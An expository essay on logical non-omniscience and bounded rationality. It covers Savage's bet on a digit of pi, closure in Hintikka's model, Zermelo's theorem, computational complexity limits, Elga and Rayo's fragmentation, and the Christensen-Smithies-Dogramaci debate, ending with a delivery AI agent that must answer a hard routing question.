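# Logical non-omniscience as a standard for evaluating bounded AI agents

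## Missed consequences and missed best moves

A logically omniscient agent believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of its beliefs. The standard theories of rational belief and choice assume logical omniscience, mostly as a simplification, but no person or computer program has it. People accept the axioms of arithmetic but doubt theorems that follow from them, and they know the rules of chess but still make moves that allow a forced mate. Philosophers call this condition logical non-omniscience, and they disagree about whether it makes an agent less rational. A missed consequence may be a defect, which counts against the agent's rationality under the standard in use, or only a limit, which does not. The dispute concerns bounded agents, which have limited time, memory or computing power, so it applies to AI systems as much as to human beings.

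### A bet on a digit of pi

The best-known example of the problem comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a version with specific payoffs. An agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and an option that pays the value of the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. Computing that digit is almost certainly out of reach. As far as Oesterheld and colleagues know, it is an open question whether any method can even guess the *n*-th digit better than chance in fewer than about *n* steps.

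Most people would take the 0.6 over the bet on the digit. With nothing to favour either value, a credence (degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) of 1/2 that the digit is 1 seems sensible. The bet is then worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6.

But chance has no part in the matter. The definition of pi settles this digit as firmly as it settles the 3 before the decimal point, and under the axioms of probability an agent who is certain of arithmetic can have only credence 0 or credence 1 in it. Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, tells agents to pick the option with the highest expected value. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, all it yields here is the instruction to calculate the digit, bet if it is 1 and take the 0.6 if it is 0. An agent that cannot do the calculation gets no help from that. (Their own theory does settle the bet,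 for an agent that meets many such bets and learns from the results.)

### Why the standard models leave no room for a missed consequence

The usual model of belief goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An agent's open worlds are the ones compatible with everything the agent believes, and the agent believes a claim exactly when it is true in all of them. For example, someone might believe that today is Friday or Saturday but have no view about which. It is Friday in some of her open worlds and Saturday in the rest, so she believes that it is not Thursday but does not believe that it is Friday.

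A set of beliefs is closed under given rules if it contains everything that follows from it by those rules. Hintikka's model forces an agent's beliefs to be closed under logical consequence. In the model, an agent believes whatever is true in every open world. If the agent believes some premises, they are all true in every open world. Any conclusion they entail is true in every world where they are all true, so it is also true in every open world, and the agent believes it. The agent also believes every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all worlds.

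This argument holds for proofs of any length. In the model, an agent that believes the basic axioms of arithmetic also believes that 33! − 1, a 37-digit number, is prime. Letting the agent consider more worlds possible does not avoid this result. If the theorem fails in a world, some axiom fails there too, so an agent that considers such a world possible no longer believes all the axioms.

Credences run into the same trouble from another side. The axioms of probability are these:

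- no claim has a credence below 0;
- every logical truth has credence 1;
- if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences.

Credences that agree with the axioms are coherent. For credences, logical omniscience means certainty of every logical truth, and the axiom about logical truths states this outright. The axioms also carry certainty from premises to conclusions. Suppose A entails B. Then B is equivalent to "either A, or B without A". Equivalent claims get equal credences, and the two alternatives exclude each other, so

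cr(B) = cr(A) + cr(B and not A) ≥ cr(A).

A coherent agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem. One of those theorems gives the 10^100-th digit of pi, so a credence of 1/2 in any claim about that digit's value is incoherent.

This incoherence is odd, though. An agent that gives 1/2 to "the digit is 1" and 1/2 to "the digit is 0" has credences that add up to 1, as they should. The agent may even know that its credences are incoherent, because it can see that each should be either 0 or 1, but not which.

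### The best move as a consequence of the rules

A player who overlooks the best move in chess has failed in the same way. Optimal play secures the best result the rules allow against any opponent, and in chess the rules alone determine that result. This is Zermelo's theorem, which goes back to a 1913 paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In its usual modern form, the theorem is that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw.

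In *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, Schwalbe and Walker (1997) went back to the German original and found that textbooks often misreport what Zermelo did. Zermelo considered two-player games without chance, with strictly opposed interests and finitely many positions. He had no rule for stopping a game and counted endless play as a draw. He was most interested in how long a player in a winning position needs to force the win, and he argued that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. His proof had a gap, which Dénes König noticed and László Kalmár later closed. Kalmár also clearly stated that in every position, either one of the players can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

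Zermelo did not use backward induction, the method of working from the end of a game to its beginning, though many authors credit him with it. According to Schwalbe and Walker, the earliest proof by this method seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. Backward induction is the easiest way to see that the value of a position follows from the rules, and a very small game is enough to show this.

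Five counters lie on a table. Two players take turns removing one or two counters, starting with White. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

| Counters left | Options for the player to move | Position for the player to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none: the opponent has just taken the last counter | lost |
| 1 | take one and leave 0 | won |
| 2 | take two and leave 0 | won |
| 3 | leave 2 or leave 1, and the opponent wins from either | lost |
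| 4 | take one and leave 3 | won |
| 5 | take two and leave 3 | won |

Each row can be worked out from the rows above it. A position is won if some legal move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every legal move leaves the opponent in a won position. So White wins from five counters by taking two, which leaves Black with three, a lost position. If White takes one instead, Black can take one of the remaining four and leave White in that lost position.

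Now suppose that White knows the rules, wants to be sure of winning, and takes one counter. White's beliefs entail that only taking two guarantees the win, and White missed the best move by missing this theorem about the game. The bottom row of the table is true in every possible world where the rules hold, so in Hintikka's model White already believes it. A coherent agent with credence 1 in the rules likewise has credence 1 in the bottom row.

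Chess is a much larger game. Its current tournament rules guarantee that every game ends, because 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move bring an automatic draw, so the same procedure could in principle label every position. But there are too many positions for any computer to finish the calculation, and nobody has proved whether, from the starting position, White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw.

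A departure from optimal play shows that a player missed a consequence only if the player was trying to secure the best guaranteed result. A strong chess player may give up a safe draw for a riskier line against a weaker opponent. Likewise, when every move loses against correct replies, a player who picks the move most likely to confuse the opponent has not overlooked anything.

### Ignorance of facts and failure to deduce

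The same choice arises if the bet is on a fair coin instead of the digit of pi, paying 1 for heads and 0 for tails, with the sure 0.6 still the alternative. An agent with credence 1/2 in heads takes the 0.6, for the same reason as before. In Hintikka's model, the coin lands heads in some of the worlds open to this agent and tails in others, and looking at the coin would rule out one group. In the pi bet, the digit is the same in every world open to an agent who believes arithmetic, so calculating it would rule out none. The standard theory classes the agent with the coin as fully rational and the agent with the digit as incoherent, though both make the same choice and could give the same reason for it.

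Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, observes that standard models such as epistemic logic, Bayesian theories and the main theories of belief revision allow for ignorance of facts but assume that agents know everything reasoning alone could establish.

Games illustrate the difference between lacking information and failing to deduce. A chess player who never learned the *en passant* rule, which lets a pawn capture a pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it, may miss a winning capture because she lacks a fact about the game. A player who knows the rule but overlooks the capture has failed to deduce. A poker player can have both kinds of ignorance, since she cannot see the other hands and may also miscalculate the odds from her own. Chess players can see the whole position, which makes chess an unusually clean test of deduction.

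Whether an agent can compute the digit of pi is a separate question from whether it falls short. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* uses running to distinguish two senses of "limitation". It is a description to say that young children cannot run a mile in under four minutes, but a judgment against a standard to say that they are not excellent runners. Someone could reject that standard without disputing anyone's mile time.

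### Evaluating, directing and blaming

The simplest standard for belief requires closure, meaning that a person ought to believe whatever their beliefs logically entail. Steinberger collects four objections to it, most of them from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A person whose beliefs entail something absurd should often give up one of those beliefs instead of accepting the absurdity. Anyone who believes the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, would have to believe theorems whose shortest proofs have more steps than the visible universe has protons. Everyone would have to fill their heads with trivia, such as "I am wearing blue socks or Elvis Presley was an alien". Someone who writes a long, careful book may reasonably believe each sentence in it while believing that it contains a mistake.

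According to Steinberger, "ought" has three different uses in this debate. An evaluation measures a state or an act against a standard of correctness, whether or not the agent could have met it. A directive guides the agent from the agent's own point of view, so the agent must for the most part be able to follow it. An appraisal supports praise or blame, so it must take account of what the agent could reasonably be expected to recognise. In his example from ethics, a man lends his bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and the friend dies in an accident on the way to work. A utilitarian who judges acts by their actual results will evaluate the loan as wrong but will not blame the man for it.

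The objection about impossibly long proofs then counts against closure as a directive and as a ground for blaming ordinary people, but not against closure as a standard of evaluation, because an evaluative "ought" does not imply "can".

Savage's bet separates the three verdicts. Suppose that the digit is 1 and that an agent with credence 1/2 takes the 0.6. Under the evaluation, both the credence and the choice are bad, since the correct credence was 1 and the choice gave up 0.4. As a directive, "bet if the digit is 1" is useless to this agent. On Steinberger's account, a usable directive has to depend on what follows from what in the agent's best estimation, and in that estimation neither value of the digit follows from anything. That leaves open which credence the agent should have in the meantime, but if 1/2 is reasonable, the 0.6 is the right choice. Under the appraisal, the agent can't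 be blamed for taking it, and the credence counts as a limit rather than a defect.

Conversely, an agent's state can pass the evaluation even though her way of reaching it deserves criticism. A gambler may be certain that the digit is 1 because she likes the number. If she happens to be right, she has exactly the credence of a logically omniscient agent and makes the same choice. Steinberger notes the parallel case in ethics, where a negligent act turns out well by luck.

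Blame depends heavily on how much one may expect of the agent. Suppose the bet is instead on the third binary digit of pi after the point, and the agent knows that pi is about 3.14. The fractional part lies between 1/8 and 1/4, so the first two digits are 0 and the third is 1. An agent who has a minute to spare and some knowledge of binary notation, but stays at credence 1/2 and takes the 0.6, gives up 0.4 through carelessness. The evaluation of the credence is the same as for the remote digit, but the appraisal is much harsher, and the directive also changes because the agent can now work out the digit. Steinberger allows such expectations to vary with the person and the setting, so a layman is not at fault for missing a relationship that a working mathematician should see at once.

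Why, then, keep a standard of evaluation that no agent can meet? John MacFarlane, whose work Steinberger discusses, argues that people seek logical knowledge to find out how they ought to revise their beliefs even now, while they are still ignorant. If that duty began only once they had found the proof, the search would lose much of its point. Steinberger more tentatively suggests that an unattainable ideal may be useful because it lets us compare how close different agents come to it. The lucky gambler is a problem for that suggestion if closeness on a single question is meant to measure how well someone reasons, because she comes closer on the question of the digit than the agent who sensibly stayed at 1/2.

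## What it means that an agent could have worked something out

On Steinberger's account, blame depends on what someone could reasonably have been expected to recognise, so judgments of blame depend heavily on what "could" means. An agent could have worked out the third binary digit of pi in a minute. In a much weaker sense, it could also have worked out the 10^100-th digit, because a method for finding it exists. Several obstacles can keep an agent from working out an answer that already follows from its beliefs.

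| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| No algorithm answers every question of this kind | Is a given sentence of first-order logic valid? |
| An algorithm exists but would take too long | What is the 10^100-th binary digit of pi? |
| The agent needs more time than it has | A logic problem that takes hours, with seconds left |
| The agent has not taken a step or two | It is raining, and if it rains the dam will break |
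| The agent has the answer in memory but does not recall it | A crossword entry that is a familiar word |

### Questions that no algorithm settles

First-order logic is the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". A first-order sentence is valid if it is true however one interprets its non-logical words. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical test of validity. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm stops on every first-order sentence and correctly reports whether it is valid.

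Half of the task is possible, because a program can confirm any valid first-order sentence by generating all proofs one after another. Kurt Gödel showed that every valid sentence has a finite proof, so the program will eventually reach one. If the sentence is not valid, the program may run forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists first-order validity as RE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose "yes" answers a program can always eventually confirm.

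The theorem is about the whole family of sentences. For any single sentence, either a program that just prints "valid" or one that just prints "not valid" gives the right answer. If an agent has missed a logical consequence of some first-order axioms, a proof of that consequence exists, but the agent has no general way to tell whether a search for a proof will ever succeed.

A stronger result holds for credences. On some subjects, even a computer with unlimited time and memory can't have coherent credences. Consider any consistent theory in which one can check finite computations step by step (a small part of ordinary arithmetic is enough). Suppose a program computes coherent credences for all sentences of arithmetic and gives every axiom of the theory credence 1. Then it also gives every theorem credence 1 and every sentence the theory refutes credence 0.

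A second program, D, returns "yes" for a sentence if the sentence's credence is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. D therefore returns "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. The technique behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem produces a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "D returns 'no' for G".

- If D returns "no" for G, one can verify that computation within the theory, so G is a theorem. But D returns "yes" for every theorem.
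- If D returns "yes" for G, one can verify that too, so the theory refutes G. But D returns "no" for every refutable sentence.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. The argument holds however much time and memory the program uses, so better hardware would not help. It also holds if the program only approximates its credences to within a tenth.

The argument requires a sufficiently rich theory. A program could give credence 1 to every sentence that is true in one fixed structure with a single object, and 0 to all the others. Its credences would be coherent, so it would give credence 1 to every valid first-order sentence, even though no algorithm can decide which sentences are valid. But its credences would rule out elementary arithmetic, which needs infinitely many numbers. The argument also does not rule out programs that keep revising their credences indefinitely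 and approach coherence over time.

Some models of ideal agents in AI theory are unattainable for a similar reason. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model agent, learns to act well in an unknown environment by weighing up every computable one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI is not itself computable. They list "logical uncertainty", the problem of combining logic with probability, among the open problems for agents smaller than the world they reason about.

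### Questions that would take too long

Propositional logic has only "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives, and an algorithm can check validity and consistency in it by using a truth table. The table has one row for each way of making the basic propositions true or false. A formula is valid if it is true in every row, and a set of beliefs is consistent if some row makes them all true. With N basic propositions, the table has 2^N rows.

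The philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, says that human beings are in a "finitary predicament", because their cognitive capacities and their time have fixed limits. He adds that a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would be in it too. In a 1986 book with the same title he used truth tables to show how soon the limits take effect. He imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and let it run for 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. The arithmetic goes like this:

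- A proton is about 10^-15 metres across and light travels 3 × 10^8 metres per second, so a row takes about 3.3 × 10^-24 seconds.
- Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10^17 seconds, which is enough for about 1.9 × 10^41 rows.
- A table for 137 propositions has about 1.7 × 10^41 rows, and a table for 138 has about 3.5 × 10^41.

The machine could not finish checking the consistency of 138 logically independent propositions, and everyone has more beliefs than that. Faster hardware would help little, because each added proposition doubles the size of the truth table, so a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more propositions.

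This calculation applies only to one crude method. Good programs for propositional logic skip most of the rows and often settle formulas with thousands of propositions. Whether any method is always fast depends on a conjecture. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with efficient algorithms. NP is the class in which a proof of a "yes" answer can be checked efficiently, and coNP is the class in which a proof of a "no" answer can be. Propositional validity is in coNP, since a single row in which the formula is false shows that it is not valid.

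It is also coNP-complete, a result that goes back to a 1971 paper by Stephen Cook. Any problem in coNP can therefore be efficiently translated into a question about propositional validity. An efficient test for validity would give efficient algorithms for everything in coNP, and P would equal NP. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that propositional validity has no efficient test is still a conjecture.

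A proof can be hard to find, and even the shortest one may be too long to write down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the pigeonhole principle, that if *n* + 1 pigeons go into *n* holes, some hole gets at least two. For each *n*, this can be written as a valid propositional formula. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest proofs of these formulas grow exponentially with *n* in resolution, a system used by many automated theorem provers. Samuel Buss showed two years later that a common textbook system has proofs that grow only polynomially. The amount of work an agent needs to reach a conclusion therefore depends partly on its rules of inference. An agent that reasons by resolution could not prove the principle for a thousand holes in any reasonable time, though a shorter proof exists in the textbook system.

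### Large boards and single positions

The result for chess does not depend on any conjecture. In *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n* (1981), Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein considered chess on boards of every size, with one king on each side, more of the other pieces as the board grows, and no rule that ends a game after a run of moves without progress. They proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is EXP-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve the problem in exponential time and that every other problem with an exponential-time algorithm translates efficiently into it. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so generalised chess has none either.

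This is a theorem about the hardest positions as the board grows without limit, and it implies very little about one position on an ordinary board. Ordinary chess has a fixed, finite number of positions, so solving all of them takes constant time, which counts as polynomial. The theorem also doesn't imply that typical positions are hard. If White has a mate in one, for example, White can find it by trying a few dozen moves.

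The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) estimates in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that perfect play on the ordinary board would take very roughly 10^60 steps. That estimate explains better than the theorem why nobody has solved chess by brute force. But a problem that takes many steps by brute force isn't necessarily hard, because there may be a shortcut. In the game with counters, where players take one or two at a time, a position is lost for the player to move exactly when the number of counters is a multiple of 3. If that number had a million digits, a player would only have to add them up to find the right move, although no computer could fill in the table of positions row by row.

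A claim that a player could have found the best move needs evidence about that position, such as how many moves ahead the player had to look and whether some pattern made the move easy to spot.

### Aaronson on having a method

Aaronson argues that an account of knowledge should include the difference between feasible and infeasible computation. One of his examples is the largest known prime number, which in 2011 was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime after that one" picks out exactly one number, and a program is guaranteed to find it, since there is always a prime between any number above 1 and its double. Yet it would be absurd to claim that number as a new record. Aaronson suggests this is because we have a fast algorithm for writing out the digits of 2^*k* − 1 for any *k*, but no comparably fast one that provably finds the next prime.

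The same idea helps with a puzzle from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people could confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by working out 40² − 3². Far fewer could immediately give the prime factors of 1591, even though the two answers have the same content. The puzzle is whether these people know the factors. Aaronson proposes asking which infinite families of questions a person can answer quickly, rather than asking about single questions. Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps. The fastest known method for factoring an *n*-digit number takes a number of steps that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of *n*. A person can therefore have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring.

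Under this approach, an agent's skills can also be closed under a set of rules without making the agent omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham gave rules for building efficiently computable functions. The rules start from simple functions such as addition and multiplication, and allow an agent to apply one function to the output of another or to repeat a step a limited number of times. The smallest class of functions closed under these rules contains exactly those computable in polynomial time. An agent with these skills can do a great deal, but it cannot play perfect chess on boards of every size.

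Aaronson raises objections to his own proposal. One is that it treats an agent as already having every efficient method, so it can't explain how the agent learns a new one. Another is that it doesn't specify which family of questions a given question belongs to. Testing whether a large number is composite is usually hard for a person, but it is trivial if the number ends in 0, so someone asked about 432,150 will know the answer if she notices the last digit. Similarly, a chess position can belong both to the family of all positions on all boards and to the family of positions with a mate in one. What an agent could have worked out therefore depends on whether it would have recognised the question as one of an easy kind.

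The last objection is that complexity classes describe how the required resources grow with the size of the input, so they have no strict implications for any finite case, such as chess on an ordinary board. The classification also depends on how input size is measured. The known methods for finding the 10^100th digit of pi take a number of steps roughly proportional to 10^100, which is exponential in the length of the numeral (101 digits). If growth is measured against the number itself, these methods would count as efficient, though no machine could carry them out.

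Aaronson replies that polynomial algorithms have usually turned out to be practical and exponential ones impractical, so a classification has explanatory force until someone shows otherwise. This is reasonable for factoring, where people deal with numbers of many sizes and can watch the difficulty grow. It is less convincing for chess, where everyone cares about one size of board. Aaronson claims only that complexity theory gives a satisfactory answer in a limiting case, when questions grow without bound, and he does not think it has come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience.

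### From hours to a single step

Some algorithm could derive most of the consequences that people miss in ordinary life, but people lack the time to work them out. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Professor Moriarty has given John Watson a hard logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson gives the right answer by noon. Experienced logicians take hours to solve it, Watson has never thought about it before, and noon is seconds away. Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note is clearly reasonable, but standard decision theory treats Watson as already certain of the solution, which implies that he would gain nothing from the small effort of looking.

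Watson could have solved the problem in an afternoon, but not in the seconds he had. If he had received it at breakfast and spent the morning reading the newspaper, we could fairly criticise how he used the morning, but at a minute to twelve he still couldn't have done the deduction in the time left.

Cherniak builds such limits into what an agent ought to infer. On his account, an agent should draw a conclusion only if the inference is sound, feasible for that agent, and apparently useful given its beliefs and desires. Someone who misses a consequence that would take longer to derive than the universe will last has done nothing irrational. Someone who derives "*p* and *p*", then "*p* and *p* and *p*", while urgent business waits, is making feasible and sound inferences that she ought not to make. (Which limits an "ought" should hold fixed is also the question behind the philosopher Jennifer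 Carr's account of rational requirements.)

Cherniak gives an example of an easy inference. A person believes that it is raining and that if it rains the dam will break. She also believes that she is standing below the dam and would drown if it broke, and she does not want to die. She needs only one step to conclude that the dam will break. In Cherniak's view, a person who never drew conclusions of this sort would not count as having those beliefs at all, since they would make no difference to what she did.

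The number of steps in a proof is only a rough guide to its difficulty, which complicates formal models of agents that take only some inference steps. Cherniak contrasts two inferences that both have short proofs. The first goes from "if *p* then *q*" to "if not *q* then not *p*". The second goes, for example, from "there is someone such that, if she pays, everyone eats" to "if everyone pays, everyone eats". People probably find the second much harder, but an agent designed differently might not, so Cherniak leaves the ranking of inferences by difficulty to psychology.

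How hard an inference is also depends on whether the agent has recalled the relevant beliefs together. Someone might believe that if he plays the trumpet the landlord will be angry, and also that he is playing the trumpet. With both beliefs in mind at once, it would be very odd for him not to conclude that the landlord will be angry. The inference is harder if he has not yet put them together, and Cherniak treats the failure to make it then as less serious.

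### Answers that are stored but not recalled

Sometimes an agent already has the answer and needs no deduction. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, two people are trying to complete an English word that consists of four blanks followed by MT. One fills in DREA. The other is stuck, although he can spell "dreamt", would use it correctly in an essay, and would say yes if someone asked him whether it ends in MT.

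Stalnaker, and before him David Lewis, suggested that the question of whether the stuck solver has the information he needs is incomplete, because a person can have access to information for some purposes and not for others. The solver has access to the spelling of "dreamt" for writing essays and for answering questions about that word, but not for filling in the blanks.

Elga and Rayo turn this idea into a decision theory. They describe an agent by an access table, in which each row pairs a type of situation with a coherent set of credences. For the stuck solver, one row covers working on the puzzle when "dreamt" has come to mind, and assigns high credence to the claim that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling. Another row covers working on the puzzle when the word has not come to mind, and assigns that claim low credence. The agent should maximise expected utility using the credences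 in the row for its current situation. If a wrong entry lowers utility as much as a right one raises it, the solver should fill in the blanks in the first situation and may well do best to leave them empty in the second. An agent whose table has only one row is the ordinary agent of Bayesian decision theory.

They use several sets of credences because a single set, even an incoherent one, cannot respect all the obvious entailments without also respecting remote ones. Suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to A*ₙ*. An agent that respects each step never has lower credence in a claim than in the one before it, so its credence in A*ₙ* is at least as high as its credence in A₁. It therefore respects the entailment from A₁ to A*ₙ*, however long the chain. With several sets, different obvious information can become available as the agent's attention shifts.

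The theory is more natural for crosswords than for mathematics. The spelling of "dreamt" is a contingent fact, so a coherent row can give it a low credence. But each row gives credence 1 to whatever is true in every possible world, including that 43 and 37 are the prime factors of 1591. Stalnaker avoids this problem by saying that the person lacks information about language, namely that the sentence "43 and 37 are the prime factors of 1591" expresses a truth. That fits some cases, but it seems strained for a mathematician who understands every word of a conjecture and can't prove it.

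The rows must also be chosen carefully, because if the situations are too narrow, the table becomes a list of everything the agent happens to do and explains none of it. Elga and Rayo want situations broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description, but they have no precise rule for separating one situation from another.

Elga and Rayo's theory does not excuse every failure to recall. An agent can act sensibly given the row it is in and still have reason to move to a better one, and they hold that rationality often requires ordinary agents to think in ways that combine their scattered information. The stuck solver may be right not to guess, but if he has plenty of time and wants to finish the puzzle, he should probably start running through the words he knows.

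## The view that every logical lapse falls short of rationality

Some philosophers agree that Watson is blameless for failing to solve, in seconds, a logic problem that takes experts hours, but still hold that he falls short of perfect rationality. They include logical omniscience in the ideal standard, so they count any missed logical consequence as a defect under that standard, however hard it was to find. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, rejects this view and singles out two extensive defences of it: David Christensen's 2004 book *Putting Logic in Its Place* and Smithies (2015), *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*.

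### Kelly, Cherry and the bear cub

Christensen describes two people, Kelly and Cherry, who both fail to conclude that Kelly is in danger. Kelly knows that a grizzly bear cub is nearby and that being near one is dangerous, but she never connects the two facts. Cherry also knows that being near a cub is dangerous, but she doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Only Kelly seems to have reasoned badly, since Cherry lacks a fact she would need to draw the conclusion.

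Kelly's mistake is a failure to respect a logical relation between claims. Someone who is more confident of "it will rain and the train will be late" than of "it will rain" makes a mistake of the same sort. Christensen argues that if we remove all such mistakes, the result "in the limit" is logical omniscience. Smithies reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Ideal rationality requires reasoning well.
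2. Reasoning well does not require certainty about every empirical fact.
3. Reasoning well does require certainty about every logical truth.
4. So ideal rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about the empirical world.

Cherry's case supports the premise about empirical facts. The premise about logical truths is the controversial one, and Smithies defends it by describing how doubts about logic affect a person's reasoning. Suppose someone doubts *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer "*q*" from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*". She may be sure that she is near a cub and that if she is near a cub she is in danger, yet be much less sure that she is in danger. Someone who accepts the reverse rule, inferring "*p*" from "*q*" and "if *p* then *q*", may conclude from being in danger that a cub is nearby.

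Smithies considers the objection that a person could reason perfectly well without having any beliefs about logic. He replies that an ideal reasoner would also reason her way to beliefs about logic and then use them in the rest of her thinking.

All these examples involve very simple rules, which are far removed from a theorem with a thousand-page proof. (Chaining many simple steps together is one way to get from one to the other, but it raises other problems.) Dogramaci thinks that Christensen and Smithies generalise from Kelly too quickly. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, whereas most people neither care nor need to care whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Following Harman, he holds that a person has to believe a consequence of what she knows only if she is or ought to be interested in it, and it is either a simple consequence or one that she recognises. By this rule, Kelly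 is at fault but someone who has never thought about Fermat's theorem is not. Kelly also falls short of the ideal of logical omniscience, so her case can't help us choose between that ideal and Dogramaci's rule.

### Why not require knowledge of every fact?

In 1993 the philosopher Richard Foley objected that knowing every logical truth is an ideal people can approach to varying degrees, but so is knowing every empirical fact. If falling short of the first ideal in any way made someone less than ideally rational, so would falling short of the second. But nobody thinks that Cherry is less than ideally rational because she doesn't know where Kelly is.

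Christensen answers that logical omniscience, unlike factual omniscience, is the limit of something we already count as good thinking. Smithies adds a thought experiment about a deceiving demon like Descartes's. If the demon makes someone hallucinate a table, her belief that a table is in front of her is false but not unreasonable. If it makes contradictions seem true to her, and she believes them for that reason, it seems to have damaged her rationality. Smithies admits that not everyone will agree. On a view like Michael Huemer's, the person who believes contradictions because they seem true could be fully rational, while on a view like Timothy Williamson's, even the person who hallucinates the table is not fully rational.

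The demon's victim gets elementary logic wrong on a massive scale. Her case supports the claim that rationality rules out too much logical error, which is how Smithies puts it at that point, but it doesn't yet show that rationality rules out all logical error.

His main reply to Foley is that our reasons for beliefs about logic come from the logical facts themselves, whereas our reasons for beliefs about the world come from experience, which can mislead. If a claim is a logical truth, he argues, that alone justifies everyone in being certain of it, and nothing else can take the justification away. On his account, a person who believes exactly what she has reason to believe can therefore be wrong about the world but not about logic. It also follows that people have justification to be certain of theorems that nobody has proved.

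This view seems to make a lucky guess as good as a proof. To avoid that result, Smithies relies on a standard distinction between having justification for a belief (propositional justification) and holding the belief in a justified way (doxastic justification). He imagines two people who believe the same theorem, Good by proving it and Bad by guessing. Both have the same justification to believe it, but only Good's belief is justified, because Bad's method could just as easily have led him to a falsehood. Smithies compares this to glancing at a hen with 48 speckles. Even if all 48 appear in your visual experience, your belief that there are exactly 48 isn't reasonable if you would have believed the same on seeing 47 or 49. On this account, people have a reason to believe a theorem before they prove it, and the proof puts them in a position to use that reason.

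Smithies uses the same distinction in an argument with Christensen about evidence of one's own mistakes. Christensen imagines that he has proved a theorem and checked the proof several times. A trusted colleague then tells him that Jocko, with whom he has just had coffee, has been slipping a drug into people's drinks. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99 per cent of those who take it, and they don't notice. Christensen thinks he should now be less confident of the theorem, even if his proof is correct. He concludes that the ideals of rationality can conflict. If he stays certain, he ignores evidence that he has made a mistake, but if he becomes less certain, his credences are incoherent. He therefore treats coherence as one of several ideals that people sometimes have to balance against each other.

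Smithies sees no conflict for an ideal agent, who could stay certain of the theorem and still wonder whether she had reached it by good reasoning. In his view, the news about the drug leaves the justification for certainty in place but stops an imperfect reasoner from using it properly.

Dogramaci questions Smithies's working assumption that rationality requires people to believe whatever they have sufficient justification to believe. A person walking down a busy street could form thousands of justified beliefs about what she sees, but she isn't irrational if she forms only a few. Dogramaci suggests that people may likewise be permitted, but not required, to believe most logical truths. This restores Foley's symmetry between logic and perception, because the same rule then covers both.

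The suggestion works well for theorems a person never considers. It helps less with someone who considers a theorem, can't prove it, and settles on a credence of 1/2. She has formed an attitude, and on Smithies' account it is not the one she has justification to hold. Dogramaci has to defend her differently, by arguing that she is not in a position to know the theorem.

### The chess comparison

Christensen also compares ideal rationality to ideal play in chess. Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000, was an extraordinarily good player, but he did not play ideal chess. We can admit this without suggesting that he was bad at the game or could have done better by trying harder. Christensen thinks that we can judge reasoning in the same way, because in epistemology "we need not grade on effort". (Whether an "ought" of rationality implies "can" is a dispute of its own.)

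Dogramaci accepts all this about chess but denies that believing is similar. A chess player has to move on each turn, but a believer doesn't have to form any attitude, and often shouldn't, because forming one would clutter her mind. Someone with no opinion about Fermat's Last Theorem therefore hasn't done anything comparable to making a weak move.

That reply depends on the believer being free to leave the question unanswered, and an AI agent at work often isn't. Suppose a delivery company's AI agent has to tell a customer by six o'clock whether one van can visit forty shops before noon. The agent has all the driving times, so the answer follows from its information. But there are about 8 × 10^47 orders in which to visit the shops, and the agent hasn't found a fast enough route or a proof that none exists. It still has to say yes or no, because silence would be as bad as a no: the customer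 would go elsewhere.

Dogramaci could point out that the customer forces the delivery agent to make a choice but not to form a belief. The agent could assign a credence of 0.7 to the claim that a route exists, compare the profit from a kept promise with the cost of a broken one, and answer on that basis. But the same is true of a chess player with ten seconds left, who has to move but doesn't have to believe that her move is the best one.

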